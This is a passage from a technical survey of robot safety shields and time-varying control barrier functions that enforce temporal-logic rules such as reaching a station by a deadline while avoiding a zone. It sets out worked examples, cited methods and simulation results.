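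A finer grid reduces the loss but takes longer to compute. In one case, shrinking the cells from 0.10 to 0.06 along each position axis and from 0.30 to 0.20 in heading increased the offline computation from about 3 minutes to 19. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of variables, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and remembering the past multiplies the number of states further. R2 doubles it, while R4, sampled once a second, multiplies it by 91 because its counter can take any whole value from 0 to 90.

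However, the abstraction only has to include what matters to the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded a simulated car using an abstraction that recorded only which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. They computed the shield in two seconds, and the shielded car never crashed. Large shields can also be hard to store. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a tool for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, rewrites the shield's decision tree as an equivalent one that is meant to be smaller.

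A grid shield also guarantees nothing between samples. If a robot moves at 1 unit per second and the shield checks it once a second, the robot can cut across a corner of zone B without being inside at any check. The designer can prevent this by enlarging B by half a unit on every side, since the robot is always within half a unit of its position at the nearest check. But then the robot can't use a strip of space that R2 allows.

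### Rules about numbers

A shield that handles only true-or-false labels can also produce impossible corrections. *Shield Synthesis for Real*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, describes this problem with rules that limit the error μ in a car engine's air-fuel mixture. One rule requires |μ| < 0.2 in one mode, and another requires |μ| < 0.02 after a change of mode. A shield that treats the two conditions as unrelated labels may set |μ| < 0.02 to true and |μ| < 0.2 to false, which no number satisfies.

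Wu and colleagues avoid this by removing impossible combinations from the game before solving it. At run time, a linear program finds actual numbers, and a further criterion selects values that keep the signal smooth. The time windows of STL become conditions on a time variable that never decreases. The shield needs no model of the system because it directly rewrites the signals that the rule restricts. That works for a command, but software cannot overwrite a robot's position, so a shield that enforces R2 needs a model of how commands affect position.

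*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) allows LTL formulas to contain comparisons between numbers. In its running example, the environment supplies an integer x at each step and the controller answers with an integer y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is at least 10, the current y must be at most x. When x is 5 and then 10, the second y must be above 9 and at most 10, so a shield replaces a y of 11 with 10.

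The method translates the formula into ordinary LTL with extra conditions that record which comparisons can hold together. The translated formula has a solution exactly when the original does. A shield can then follow one fixed strategy for the true-or-false part or use the whole winning region. Rodríguez and colleagues show that using the winning region leads to fewer unnecessary corrections but takes longer to compute. The method requires a theory of numbers in which a certain class of formulas is decidable. Each comparison can only use numbers from a single step, so the language as they define it cannot state that the next position equals the current position plus the velocity.

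In *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications*, Baird and Coogan start from the rule that a temperature may exceed a threshold for no more than 2 seconds in any 4-second window. They say this rule "cannot be posed as an invariance condition", which is true if the state is the temperature alone. If the state also includes the last 4 seconds of readings, the rule becomes an invariance property, and they note that earlier researchers treated a slice of history as a larger state in this way.

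Their own filter uses no grid. At each step it searches for a sequence of future inputs whose first input is as close as possible to the proposed one. The sequence must keep the STL rule satisfied at recent and upcoming steps and bring the system to a set where a known strategy can satisfy the rule forever. This set resembles the safe set at the end of a backup manoeuvre. If the system starts in a suitable state, each solution ensures that another will exist at the next step.

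Baird and Coogan tested the filter on a simulated object whose acceleration is the input. Its position had to stay between 0.9 and 1.1, but could leave that range for up to 2 seconds if it then came back for 2 seconds. In these easy cases, with the input fixed at full acceleration, each decision took about 0.01 seconds with one-second steps and 0.04 seconds with quarter-second steps. The filter solves a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such problems are NP-hard, so the method suits short time windows and fairly simple formulas. It also requires an exact discrete-time model, and Baird and Coogan leave bounded uncertainty for later work.

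### Rules that change while the robot moves

A robot exploring an unknown building discovers obstacles as it goes, so its rule keeps changing. Computing a shield in advance for every possible map is infeasible. Even on the coarsest grid that Corsi and colleagues used, the robot's field of view has 400 cells, each of which may or may not contain an obstacle, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible maps.

Instead, they compute one shield for each cell, as if it held the only obstacle. At run time they take the shields for the cells that hold obstacles and keep only the actions that all these shields allow. This can leave a state with no action, for instance if one shield allows only "left" and another only "right". The algorithm therefore removes such states, then repeatedly removes any state that can no longer avoid the removed ones. The result is the most permissive shield for all the obstacles together.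 The method relies on safety rules having a single most permissive controller, so it does not carry over directly to liveness.

Obstacles may also lie just outside the field of view, so the shield treats everything beyond the edge as forbidden. If the newest view leaves no safe action, the robot continues under the previous shield. This guarantees safety as long as the obstacles do not move. In 70 random test problems on each of three grids, combining shields was up to five times faster than computing a new one. It still took up to a few seconds per step on average, whereas the robot's model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. The robot also sometimes got stuck. The changing rules are all invariance properties, so the method does not yet cover a version of R2 in which the stations change.

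### Clocks instead of counters

A step counter becomes unwieldy when timing must be precise. With steps of a hundredth of a second, R4 would need about 9,000 counter values. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) replaces the counter with timed automata, which have continuously running, real-valued clocks that they can reset. Its introductory example is a light that must keep its setting for between 1 and 5 time units after someone switches it on. The solver groups clock values into zones, sets described by inequalities such as 1 < x < 5, instead of listing them one by one.

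Waiting becomes an action in this game. A timed pre-shield allows "wait" until the last moment before the deadline, then removes it, so the controller must act. A timed post-shield can take over at that moment. It has no information about whether the controller was about to act, so it may override a controller that would have met the deadline.

Handing control back to the system is harder than taking it, because the shield can observe the system's outputs but not its internal clocks. After an error, the shield's record of elapsed time may not match the system's. Bloem and colleagues guarantee recovery only if the error happens once and is on a list of faults prepared in advance. Even then, recovery is impossible for some systems, such as one that never resets a clock after a fault has changed it.

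Bloem and colleagues tested post-shields on simulated lines of 2 to 10 cars, in which a learned controller had to keep each car more than 5 metres behind the next. Without a shield, 983 of 1,000 runs with ten cars ended in a crash, compared with none of the runs with six cars. With a shield, there were no crashes. But in every case, controllers trained with the shield earned less reward than controllers given it only after training, averaging 342 compared with 608 for ten cars. The shield has to guard against the lead car braking as hard as it can at the worst moment, which rarely happened in the simulation. The lower reward from training with a shield contrasts with the experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, in which shields often sped up learning, and Bloem and colleagues say it needs more study.

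Timed automata remove the need to count time in steps, but everything else still needs a finite model. A robot's position, for example, doesn't change at the one fixed rate that all clocks share, so the model must represent it as a finite set of locations.

### Enforcing progress without a deadline

No finite trace violates R5, so its safety automaton never enters a bad state, and a safety shield blocks nothing. The shields that Anand and colleagues built for omega-regular properties use three kinds of instruction. The first kind identifies actions the robot must never take, and the second identifies actions it must eventually stop taking. The third kind applies to groups of actions that make progress. If the robot keeps returning to a place where it could take an action from such a group, it must take actions from that group again and again.

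To enforce the third instruction, the shield counts how often the robot has passed up a chance to make progress. It multiplies this count by a setting γ, adds the result to the probability of the helpful action, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. It sets any probability at or below a threshold θ to zero.

Suppose a learned controller in the cell next to A moves to A with probability 0.2 and stays put with probability 0.8, and let γ and θ both be 0.1. After 10 missed chances, the weight of moving is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 out of a total of 2, so its probability is 60%. After 70 missed chances, the probability of staying is 0.8/8 = 0.1, so the shield removes that option and the robot moves to A. The shield in effect adds a deadline that depends on γ, θ and the controller's original probabilities. Smaller values of γ and θ let the robot wait longer, and Anand and colleagues prove that the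 loss in discounted reward can be made arbitrarily small, provided that the rule is achievable from every state.

The guarantee holds only if the shield has the complete finite graph of possible transitions, though not their probabilities, and the robot starts in a state from which it can satisfy the rule. The controller must also give every action some chance of being chosen, which a designer can arrange by adding a little randomness. The designer can aim for certain success even if the environment may behave as badly as the graph permits, but from fewer states than allow success with probability 1 when outcomes are truly random.

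For a continuous robot, the finite graph is the hardest assumption to meet. A grid model that includes extra outcomes still preserves safety, though the shield may block more actions than necessary. For liveness, the extra outcomes can make progress look impossible. If a robot needs several steps to cross a large cell, the model allows it to stay in that cell after every step, and therefore forever. Anand and colleagues say the method still needs an abstraction that overestimates what can happen for the safety part of a rule, underestimates it for the liveness part, and lets a designer measure interference. They leave developing it to future work.

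## Time-varying barrier functions for signal temporal logic

A fixed set can force the robot to reach station A, but it then keeps the robot there. Lindemann and Dimarogonas avoided this in 2019 by using a set that changes over time. The set starts large enough to contain the robot, shrinks until it lies inside A at the deadline, and is then removed. A robot that stays inside the set must be in A at the deadline and can leave afterwards.

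The barrier is now a function b(x, t) of both state and time, and the set it protects at time t is C(t), the states where b(x, t) ≥ 0. The value of b changes because the robot moves and also because the set does, so the barrier condition gains a term, the derivative with respect to time:

∇b(x, t)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + ∂b/∂t ≥ −α(b(x, t))

While the set shrinks, ∂b/∂t is negative and the robot's motion has to compensate. The left side is the total rate of change of b along the trajectory, so the earlier proof still shows that b never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above.

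The barrier condition is still linear in the input u, so a quadratic program can compute u. Lindemann and Dimarogonas choose the smallest acceptable input. Choosing the acceptable input closest to a proposed one instead turns the controller into a filter. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) uses time-varying barriers to shield a reinforcement learner that has STL tasks.

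### Candidate barriers and valid barriers

A moving set can disappear from around the robot or move faster than the robot can follow. Lindemann and Dimarogonas call b a candidate barrier if, from every starting point in the initial set, some continuous path stays inside C(t) the whole time. This requires more than C(t) never being empty. If C(t) consists of two separate regions and one shrinks to nothing, the other remains, but no continuous path that starts in the shrinking region can stay inside C(t).

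A candidate barrier is valid if, at every time and every state in C(t), some available input satisfies the barrier condition. Unlike candidacy, validity depends on the robot as well as the set. For example, a disc around A that shrinks at 3 units per second is a candidate until it closes up, because a fast enough point could stay inside, but it is not valid for a robot with a top speed of 1 unit per second.

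### R3 as a shrinking disc

R3 requires the robot to be in A at some time between 5 and 15 seconds. Lindemann and Dimarogonas encode it as

b(x, t) = γ(t) − ‖x − (10, 0)‖, with γ(t) = 10 − t/3

Here γ(t) is the radius of a disc centred on A. At t = 0 the radius is 10 and the robot is 10 units from the centre, so b = 0 and the robot starts on the disc's edge. At t = 15 the radius is 5, so b equals h, the function that describes A. If b ≥ 0 at that time, the robot is in A and R3 holds.

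The barrier condition also gives the speed the robot needs. Let d be its distance from the centre of A. Then b' = −1/3 − d', and for a robot that follows velocity commands the condition becomes

d' ≤ α(b) − 1/3

On the edge of the disc, b and α(b) are zero, so the robot must move inward at at least 1/3 unit per second. It starts on the edge, so it must set off immediately. The fixed barrier for R3 required more than twice that minimum speed at the start. A robot ahead of schedule has more freedom. With α(b) = b², an example from Lindemann and Dimarogonas, a robot 1 unit inside the edge may even move away from A at up to 2/3 unit per second.

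The designer can also require a margin. If the disc shrinks to radius 3 instead of 5, R3 holds with robustness of at least 2, but the edge moves inward at about 0.47 units per second.

### Recipes for always, eventually and until

The example works because b ≤ h at the deadline, so b ≥ 0 implies h ≥ 0 at that time. The constructions for the three temporal operators differ only in when b ≤ h must hold. Let the time window run from s to e.

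| Formula | What the barrier must satisfy |
|---|---|
| G[s,e] (h ≥ 0) | b(x, t) ≤ h(x) for every t from s to e |
| F[s,e] (h ≥ 0) | b(x, t′) ≤ h(x) at one time t′ in the window, chosen in advance |
| (h₁ ≥ 0) U[s,e] (h₂ ≥ 0) | b₂(x, t′) ≤ h₂(x) at one chosen time t′ in the window, and b₁(x, t) ≤ h₁(x) for every t from s to t′ |

In every case, b must also be non-negative at the start. For "until", a smooth approximation of the minimum combines b₁ and b₂ into one barrier (see the next section).

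Lindemann and Dimarogonas illustrate "always" with the rule that a robot must be within 10 units of the point (10, 5) from 5 to 15 seconds. They keep the robot inside a disc around that point, whose radius at t seconds is 11e^(−0.4796t) + 9. The radius starts at 20, which easily includes the robot at the origin, and reaches 10 at 5 seconds. An exponential suits "always" because it falls quickly before the window opens and then only slowly, in this case towards 9.

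The recipe for "until" enforces the first condition only from time s, but the paper's definition of the operator requires it from time 0. For "stay out of B until you are in A, at some time between 5 and 15 seconds", the recipe would let the robot cross B in the first 5 seconds. Requiring b₁ ≤ h₁ from time 0 fixes this.

### The formulas and robots that the proof covers

The 2019 method accepts formulas that apply a single temporal operator, G (always), F (eventually) or U (until), to conditions of the form h(x) ≥ 0. The conditions may be negated or joined by "and", and the resulting formulas may also be joined by "and". The method does not allow "or" or nested temporal operators.

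The proof also assumes that the robot's inputs are unlimited and that the matrix g(x)g(x)ᵀ is positive definite, so the inputs can push the state in every direction. The controller can then cancel the motion f(x) and move the state at any velocity. The designer therefore only has to find a candidate barrier, because with such inputs a candidate is valid except possibly where the gradient of b vanishes. The braking vehicle from the earlier section does not meet these assumptions, because its input directly changes speed but not position.

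Finally, the set must either only grow or only shrink between switches. A switch happens when the controller drops a barrier whose window has ended. While the set shrinks, the gradient of b may be zero only inside the set's final shape, which rules out some combinations of a goal and an obstacle. Dropping a barrier can only enlarge the set, so the robot is still inside after each switch, and the proof can treat each interval between switches separately. *STL-GCS* (2026), which combines time-varying barriers with a planner, uses the same interval-by-interval argument.

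### Five robots with one formula

Lindemann and Dimarogonas tested the method in a simulation of five robots that could move in any direction. Each had a position and a heading, so the system had 15 state variables. A single formula described 90 seconds of work and used all three operators:

- Eventually: robots 1 and 2 had to come within 10 units of each other between 10 and 30 seconds, and the formula set further meetings and destinations.
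- Until: robot 3 had to stay near one point until it had turned to a given heading, and robot 4 had to hold a post until robot 5 could take over.
- Always: robot 3 had to be near the centre of the workspace from 70 to 90 seconds, and robots 1 to 4 had to stay in the workspace throughout.

The trajectory satisfied the whole formula. The quadratic program took 5 milliseconds on average on a two-core 1.8 GHz computer, half of the 10 milliseconds between control updates. A grid with 100 points per variable would have needed 10³⁰ cells, too many to build a shield on.

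The task was easier in simulation than it would be on real robots. The wheels had no speed limit, and a repulsive term in the robots' dynamics, rather than the formula, prevented collisions.

### What a moving set guarantees for R1 to R5

| Rule | Within the 2019 fragment? | What a moving set can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | yes | the rule itself, with a barrier that does not change |
| R2 | no, because it contains "or" | a timetable: be in A by a set time, and stay out of B until then |
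| R3 | yes | presence in A at a chosen time in the window |
| R4 | no, because F is inside G | a timetable for a mission of fixed length: be in A at 90, 180, 270 seconds and so on |
| R5 | no, because it has no deadline | nothing, since no finite list of deadlines implies it |

The timetable for R2 can be very simple. In the earlier example, zone B was a disc of radius 2 centred at (0, 10), and its nearest point is about 12 units from the centre of A. The disc for R3 never extends more than 10 units from that centre, so it does not touch B. The R3 barrier therefore also enforces R2 by keeping the robot out of B for 15 seconds, at which point the robot is in A and may go anywhere. However, R2 alone does not require the robot to go to A.

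Even for R3, the guarantee is stronger than the rule requires. The designer fixes γ before the robot moves, and γ determines how quickly the robot must approach A. If the robot's top speed is 1 unit per second, then at time t it can reach the edge of A by the 15th second from any distance up to 20 − t. The table compares that distance with the radius in Lindemann and Dimarogonas's example.

| Time | Radius with γ(t) = 10 − t/3 | Largest distance from which R3 is still possible |
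|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | 20 |
| 5 s | 8.3 | 15 |
| 10 s | 6.7 | 10 |
| 15 s | 5 | 5 |

Under the slow schedule, the robot cannot wait at the origin. With γ(t) = 20 − t, it could wait until the 10th second but would then have to travel at full speed. Shrinking the disc late rather than slowly allows more behaviour but requires a faster robot.

The barrier function has no memory, so whatever the choice of γ, a robot that visited A at 5 seconds still has to be there again at 15 seconds, even though the second visit is unnecessary.

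### Shrinking no faster than the robot can follow

The barrier for R3 is h plus a term that depends only on time, b = h(x) + 5 − t/3. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) gives this as the general form of time-varying barriers for STL. Wiltz and Dimarogonas point out in *Set-Invariance Methods for Spatiotemporally Constrained Systems* that adding such a term can invalidate a barrier that was valid without it. If the robot's inputs are limited, the set where b ≥ 0 may shrink faster than the robot can follow.

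*From Time-Invariant to Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions* (2024) works out how fast a time-varying barrier's set may shrink. The barrier has the form b(x) + λ(t), where b is a time-invariant barrier and λ(t) ≥ 0 enlarges the set that b defines.

First, b must satisfy the barrier condition wherever b(x) ≥ −Λ, including outside its own set, where Λ is the largest enlargement the designer wants. Outside the set, where b is negative, the condition requires that some permitted input make b rise at or above a known minimum rate. Wiltz and Dimarogonas call such a barrier Λ-shiftable. Not every barrier has this property. In *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions* (2025), they construct a system whose barrier works on a disc of radius 1, but at some points just outside the disc b falls whatever the input.

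Second, λ must not fall too fast:

λ'(t) ≥ α(−λ(t))

On the edge of the enlarged set, where b = −λ, the robot can raise b at a rate of at least −α(−λ). The inequality keeps the set from shrinking faster than this rate. The theorem requires α to be convex or concave for negative values, or a suitable convex or concave bound in its place.

For the example robot with top speed 1, let b = −d², where d is the distance from the centre of A. Driving straight at A raises b at a rate of 2d, or 2√(−b), so α(−ξ) = −2√ξ. The fastest-decreasing λ permitted then solves λ' = −2√λ, and one solution is λ(t) = (20 − t)². The resulting set is the disc d ≤ 20 − t, so the method derives the most permissive disc in the table above from the robot's speed limit.

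Most designers use a linear α, but then λ can only decay exponentially and never reaches zero. For the example robot, the best linear α gives a disc that starts at a radius of about 14.3 instead of 20. Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025) use a square-root α for a three-wheeled robot that has limited wheel speeds and must visit a series of points on time. Each disc shrinks at a constant speed and closes to a point exactly at its deadline.

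Finding a good α can be hard. For a simplified quadcopter, a formula gave a linear α with slope 0.1, while a numerical search showed that 0.7 was possible. With the larger slope, the vehicle reached its destination much sooner in simulation.

The 2024 paper tests the method on a simulated pendulum with an extra destabilising force and inputs restricted to the range −20 to 20. The formula required the angle to stay within 1.42 radians throughout, within 0.45 during one time window, and within 0.225 from a later time onward. The pendulum stayed within all three limits. Changing the schedule would require only a new λ, because b encodes what the pendulum can do and does not depend on the schedule.

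Computing b is still the most computationally demanding step. In *Predictive Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions and its Application to Time-Varying Constraints*, Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025) compute shiftable barriers numerically for systems with limited inputs. The designer must already know some states from which the system can stay safe forever, but can choose α freely.

The form b(x) + λ(t) also restricts the set's shape to the level sets of b. *Decoupled Design of Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions via Equivariances* (2025) uses symmetries in the dynamics to allow the set to change in more ways. Guaranteeing several moving constraints at once under input limits remains an open problem. The theorem covers one barrier at a time, and even when each of two barriers can be satisfied separately, there may be no input that satisfies both.

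### Letting a backup manoeuvre set the pace

*Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does not use γ. It starts from the backup barriers described earlier, with station A as the set that the backup controller must reach within T seconds. The robot can then always reach A, but it can postpone the trip forever. The method therefore shortens the horizon T as the deadline approaches. With 2 seconds left, the backup controller must be able to reach A within 2 seconds, and with no time left the robot must be in A.

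Let y be the point where the simulated backup trajectory ends. It moves when the robot moves, and it also moves backwards along the trajectory as the horizon shrinks. The barrier condition includes both effects:

∇h(y)·(J x' − F(y)) ≥ −α(h(y))

J measures how much y changes when the present state changes, and F(y) is the velocity at y under the backup controller. Without the F(y) term, the condition would protect only a set with a constant horizon.

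If the example robot's backup drives straight to A at full speed and the horizon is long enough, the protected set for R3 is again the disc of radius 20 − t. Simulating the backup takes the place of the designer's schedule. Zhang and colleagues plan the backup at each step rather than fixing it in advance, using an optimiser that maximises robustness and requires the plan to end in the target.

The test of the filter used a simulated robot controlled through its acceleration, a case that the 2019 proof excludes. Over 6 seconds, the robot had to avoid a round obstacle, reach one disc between 0.2 and 3 seconds, and reach another between 3.2 and 6 seconds. The filter corrected a preset stream of acceleration commands. The robot reached the discs at 2.77 and 5.76 seconds, each about a quarter of a second before the deadline, and never touched the obstacle.

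The method covers "eventually", "always" and "and", but not "until". Its rule for "always" is weaker than the 2019 recipe because the condition must already hold when its window opens, and the filter does nothing to bring the robot there in time. When the barrier for a target switches on, the robot must already be close enough for the backup to reach the target within the horizon, which was 2 seconds in the test.

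This method plans a backup for every target at every step, so it needs the most computation of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compare, including the 2019 one. They give no solve times. To reduce computation, the quadratic program checks the obstacle condition only at the robot's current state and relies on the planner for the rest of the backup trajectory.

### Training the schedule

A designer can also have a neural network choose the schedule. In *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that the 2019 paper builds its barriers by example and gives no general procedure, and they supply one for F ("eventually") and G ("always"). For F, the time-dependent term is a falling straight line. It must start high enough that the allowed region includes the robot, and it must be negative by the end of the window.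 For G, the term is a decaying exponential that must be negative when the window opens. Any line or curve that meets these conditions encodes the rule, so training can choose among them.

Their controller has three trained parts. One network sets the lines and curves based on the starting state. Another computes a proposed input at each step. The third part, an extension of BarrierNet, adjusts how strongly each barrier acts and then solves the quadratic program. The program's solution is differentiable, so training can adjust all three parts to increase the robustness of the trajectories. The barrier conditions use second derivatives where necessary, as for a robot whose control input is acceleration.

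The controller also drops an "eventually" barrier as soon as the robot is in the target during the window. For R3, this adds the one bit of memory that the 2019 barrier lacks, so an early visit counts.

The program may still have no solution when inputs are limited. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the score that training maximises so that it also measures how far the barriers are from making the program unsolvable and whether the inputs stay within their limits.

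They compared several versions on a simulated robot with accelerations limited to between −10 and 10. It had to reach one region within 2 seconds and another between 2 and 5 seconds, and avoid two obstacles throughout. The robustness in the table covers both the task and the input limits, and each figure is the approximate peak over 500 training iterations.

| Version | Peak robustness |
|---|---|
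| Barrier strength constant during each run | 0.45 |
| Barrier strength varies during the run | 0.6 |
| Barrier strength varies, and training also rewards solvability | 0.7 |

The second version sometimes broke the input limits during training, which made its robustness negative. The third version's robustness stayed positive throughout. An untrained controller with randomly chosen schedules that met all the conditions reached the first region but missed the second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the 0.1 seconds between control updates, during which the barrier condition can fail. Some runs with constant barrier strength also passed through an obstacle. In a second test, a robot that steers like a car had to avoid three obstacles, and all ten sample runs of the third version succeeded.

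Liu and colleagues prove that the trajectory satisfies the formula if the program has a solution at every moment, but training only makes this likely. After an initial phase, the program does not enforce the input limits, which affect the controller only through the score. A robot that starts somewhere unlike the training examples could therefore need more acceleration than its motors can deliver.

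## Combining several barriers: all of, one of, one after another

The constructions so far turn one timed requirement into one barrier, but most missions have several requirements. The formula for the five simulated robots joined nine requirements with "and". A mission may also offer a choice, such as recharging at either of two stations, or require visits that the robot can only make one after another.

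### All of: the smallest margin

If b₁ and b₂ encode two requirements, both hold when the smaller of b₁ and b₂ is non-negative. The minimum is awkward to use as a barrier, though, because it has a kink wherever b₁ and b₂ are equal. It has no gradient there, and the filter's commands can jump. Lindemann and Dimarogonas therefore replace the minimum of p barriers with a smooth function:

b = −ln(e^(−b₁) + … + e^(−b_p))

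The sum is always larger than its largest term, which comes from the smallest barrier, so b is always below that barrier's value. Keeping b ≥ 0 therefore satisfies every requirement.

The combined barrier b excludes some states that meet every requirement. If two barriers both equal 0.5, then b = 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19, so the filter excludes the state. With p barriers, b is at most ln p below the smallest one. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, multiply the exponents by a constant κ and divide the logarithm by it, which reduces the largest gap to (ln p)/κ, or about 0.07 for two barriers and κ = 10. A very large κ brings back the kink and can cause numerical problems.

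Adding requirements can also leave the robot nowhere to be. Lindemann and Dimarogonas give this formula as an example:

F[5,15](‖x‖ ≤ 10) ∧ G[55,60](‖x − (100, 100)‖ ≤ 10)

The robot has to be near the origin at some time between 5 and 15 seconds, and near (100, 100) from 55 to 60 seconds. These requirements don't conflict. But if the first barrier stays in force after its disc has shrunk, the robot has to be in two discs about 121 units apart by the 55th second, so the combined set is empty.

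To fix this, they delete each barrier when its time window ends. After 15 seconds only the second barrier remains, and its disc can close in on (100, 100). The deletion times come from the formula, so the designer knows them in advance.

Deleting a barrier at the end of its window can still be too late. A robot with a top speed of 2.5 could satisfy this formula by leaving the first disc at 5 seconds, but it needs a speed of about 3 if it has to stay until 15 seconds.

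### A goal behind an obstacle

Deletion does not help when two requirements conflict while both apply. Lindemann and Dimarogonas give the example of a robot that must stay at least 15 units from (50, 50) for 15 seconds and come within 10 units of (90, 90) between 5 and 15 seconds.

The gradient of the smooth minimum is a weighted average of the gradients of b₁ and b₂, with more weight on the smaller barrier. Directly behind the obstacle, the obstacle's barrier pushes the robot back and the target's barrier pushes it forward. These pushes cancel where the two barriers are equal, at about (38, 38) in the paper's plot for 1.2 seconds. There, the input has no first-order effect on b, and b keeps falling as the target's disc shrinks. A sideways step would raise b, but only to second order, and the barrier condition includes only first-order changes.

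This can happen from a starting point as ordinary as the origin, which lies on the line through the obstacle and the target. A robot that follows velocity commands from there gets no sideways push from either barrier. Lindemann and Dimarogonas's proof does not cover this formula.

Giving the quadratic program a separate inequality for each barrier doesn't solve the problem. Molnar and Ames worked out when such a program has a solution, for fixed sets and unlimited inputs. It has one exactly when, for all non-negative weights λᵢ,

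Σ λᵢ∇hᵢ·g = 0 implies Σ λᵢ(∇hᵢ·f + αᵢ(hᵢ)) ≥ 0

If the input cancels out of some weighted sum of the inequalities, the remaining terms alone must satisfy that summed inequality. For a robot between two fixed walls, the remaining terms are α₁(h₁) + α₂(h₂), which is never negative inside the corridor. If one wall moves inward at speed s, the sum becomes α₁(h₁) + α₂(h₂) − s, which is negative once the corridor is narrow enough. The robot behind the obstacle is in such a corridor, between the obstacle and the shrinking edge of the target's disc.

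The backup filter of Zhang and colleagues plans a route to the target at every step, so it does not rely on the gradient alone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Decomposition Approach for Signal Temporal Logic Control*, instead use barriers only for the "always" requirements and handle the "eventually" requirements with a term in the objective that rewards getting closer to the target. In their simulation, a robot reached three regions on time and avoided two obstacles, while a controller that put the whole formula into the objective missed one region and hit an obstacle. But rewarding the robot for approaching a region does not ensure that it arrives by the deadline, so this method loses the guarantee for rules like R3.

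### Valid one at a time, impossible together

When inputs are limited, requirements can conflict even if their gradients point in similar directions. In *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Yang and He (2026) simulate a drone that must stay within 500 metres of each of two fixed points 200 metres apart. The drone is about 450 metres from both points, flying away at 20.45 m/s, and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² along each axis.

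At first the filter has many acceptable inputs. After one half-second step, each range limit requires the drone to accelerate at about 2.1 m/s² towards the point that limit is measured from. Braking straight back gives only about 1.95 m/s² towards each point. Veering towards one point gives 2.4 m/s² towards it but only 1.5 m/s² towards the other. The drone can therefore meet either limit but not both.

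Yang and He measure how close a filter is to this situation with a joint-feasibility margin. For each permitted input, they find the smallest slack among the inequalities, and the margin is the largest of these values over all permitted inputs. The program has a solution exactly when the margin is at least zero. In the example, the margin falls from 12.0 to −0.19 m/s² in a single step, so a filter that checks only the present moment gives no useful warning.

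Their controller compares nine candidate inputs, ranging from the usual filter's command to the input with the largest margin, and predicts the margin each would leave after one step. It then picks the input closest to the usual command that leaves enough margin. In the example, the margin after the next step is 1.46 instead of −0.19.

They also simulated four drones on a mission near the limit of their communication range. The usual filter ran out of acceptable inputs about 32 seconds into all 20 trials, while the new controller completed all 20. On an easier mission, the new controller never changed the usual filter's commands. Looking one step ahead was enough in these simulations, but it does not prove that an acceptable input will always exist.

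*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that upper and lower limits on several quantities are always compatible if the inputs are unlimited and can move each quantity independently.

Sometimes the requirements contradict each other. In *Control Barrier Functions for Multi-Agent Systems under Conflicting Local Signal Temporal Logic*, Lindemann and Dimarogonas describe three robots that must each follow a different leader while staying within 0.3 units of that leader and of one another. The leaders move around a circle of radius 1, evenly spaced, so they are always about 1.7 units apart. Any one robot can complete its task if the others cooperate, but the three cannot all complete theirs.

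For such cases they add a slack variable ε ≥ 0 to the barrier condition:

b' ≥ −α(b) − ε

The quadratic program penalizes ε, so it relaxes the condition only when necessary. If α is linear and ε never exceeds some value ε_max, b never falls below α⁻¹(−ε_max). The robot then stays in an enlarged set, which may include states that break the rule.

### One of: unions and branches that close

"Or" corresponds to a union of sets. For a rectangular obstacle, Molnar and Ames require the robot to be left of it, right of it, above it or below it. Each option is a half-plane with its own function hᵢ, and the robot is safe when the largest hᵢ is non-negative. Like the minimum, the maximum has kinks, in this case at the obstacle's corners. The smooth version for N options is

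h = (1/κ) ln(e^(κh₁) + … + e^(κh_N)) − c/κ

Without the buffer c, h would exceed the true maximum by up to (ln N)/κ, and the set would include slivers of the obstacle near its corners. Setting c = ln N removes them. With four half-planes and κ = 2, the buffer lowers h by about 0.69. Since only two half-planes meet at a corner, Molnar and Ames use c = ln 2 in their simulation, which lowers h by half as much and fits the corners more closely.

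The method also handles nested "and" and "or" conditions. For a robot that must avoid three rectangles, it combines 12 half-planes in one formula, using "or" within each rectangle and "and" between rectangles. In simulation, the filtered robot passed all three obstacles and reached its goal. The formula has no deadlines, and it is only a candidate barrier function because the construction does not guarantee that an acceptable input exists everywhere.

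With deadlines, the sets change over time and "or" becomes harder to enforce. Suppose the example workspace has a second station D, a disc of radius 5 centred at (−10, 0), and the robot must be in A or D by the 15th second. The designer draws a shrinking disc around each station. At the origin the two barriers are equal and their gradients are opposite, so a smooth maximum of the two has zero gradient there. A step toward either station would help, but again only to second order.

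Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions*, keep the true maximum and minimum. Where several barriers tie, their controller solves one small optimisation problem for each. Each problem uses its barrier's gradient and allows only motion into the region where that barrier determines the overall value. The controller then applies the solution with the lowest objective value. At the origin, one solution moves the robot right and the other moves it left, and the controller can apply either because their objective values are equal.

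The controller also permanently drops an option once its barrier becomes negative, because "or" requires the robot to satisfy at least one option from beginning to end. If the controller only kept the maximum of the barriers non-negative, the robot could follow one option at first and then switch to another whose conditions it had already broken.

The record of dropped options is a form of memory, and it brings the method close to R2. Suppose zone B is a rectangle, the mission has a fixed length, and the designer chooses 15 seconds as the time for visiting A. Under R2, the robot then has two options. It can stay out of B until it visits A at 15 seconds, or stay out of B for the whole mission. If the robot follows the shrinking disc into A, it completes the first option and the controller removes the barrier around B. If it leaves the disc early, the controller drops that option and keeps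 B closed. Unlike the moving set described earlier, this method doesn't force the robot to visit A. It is still stricter than R2, because a visit at any other time doesn't open B.

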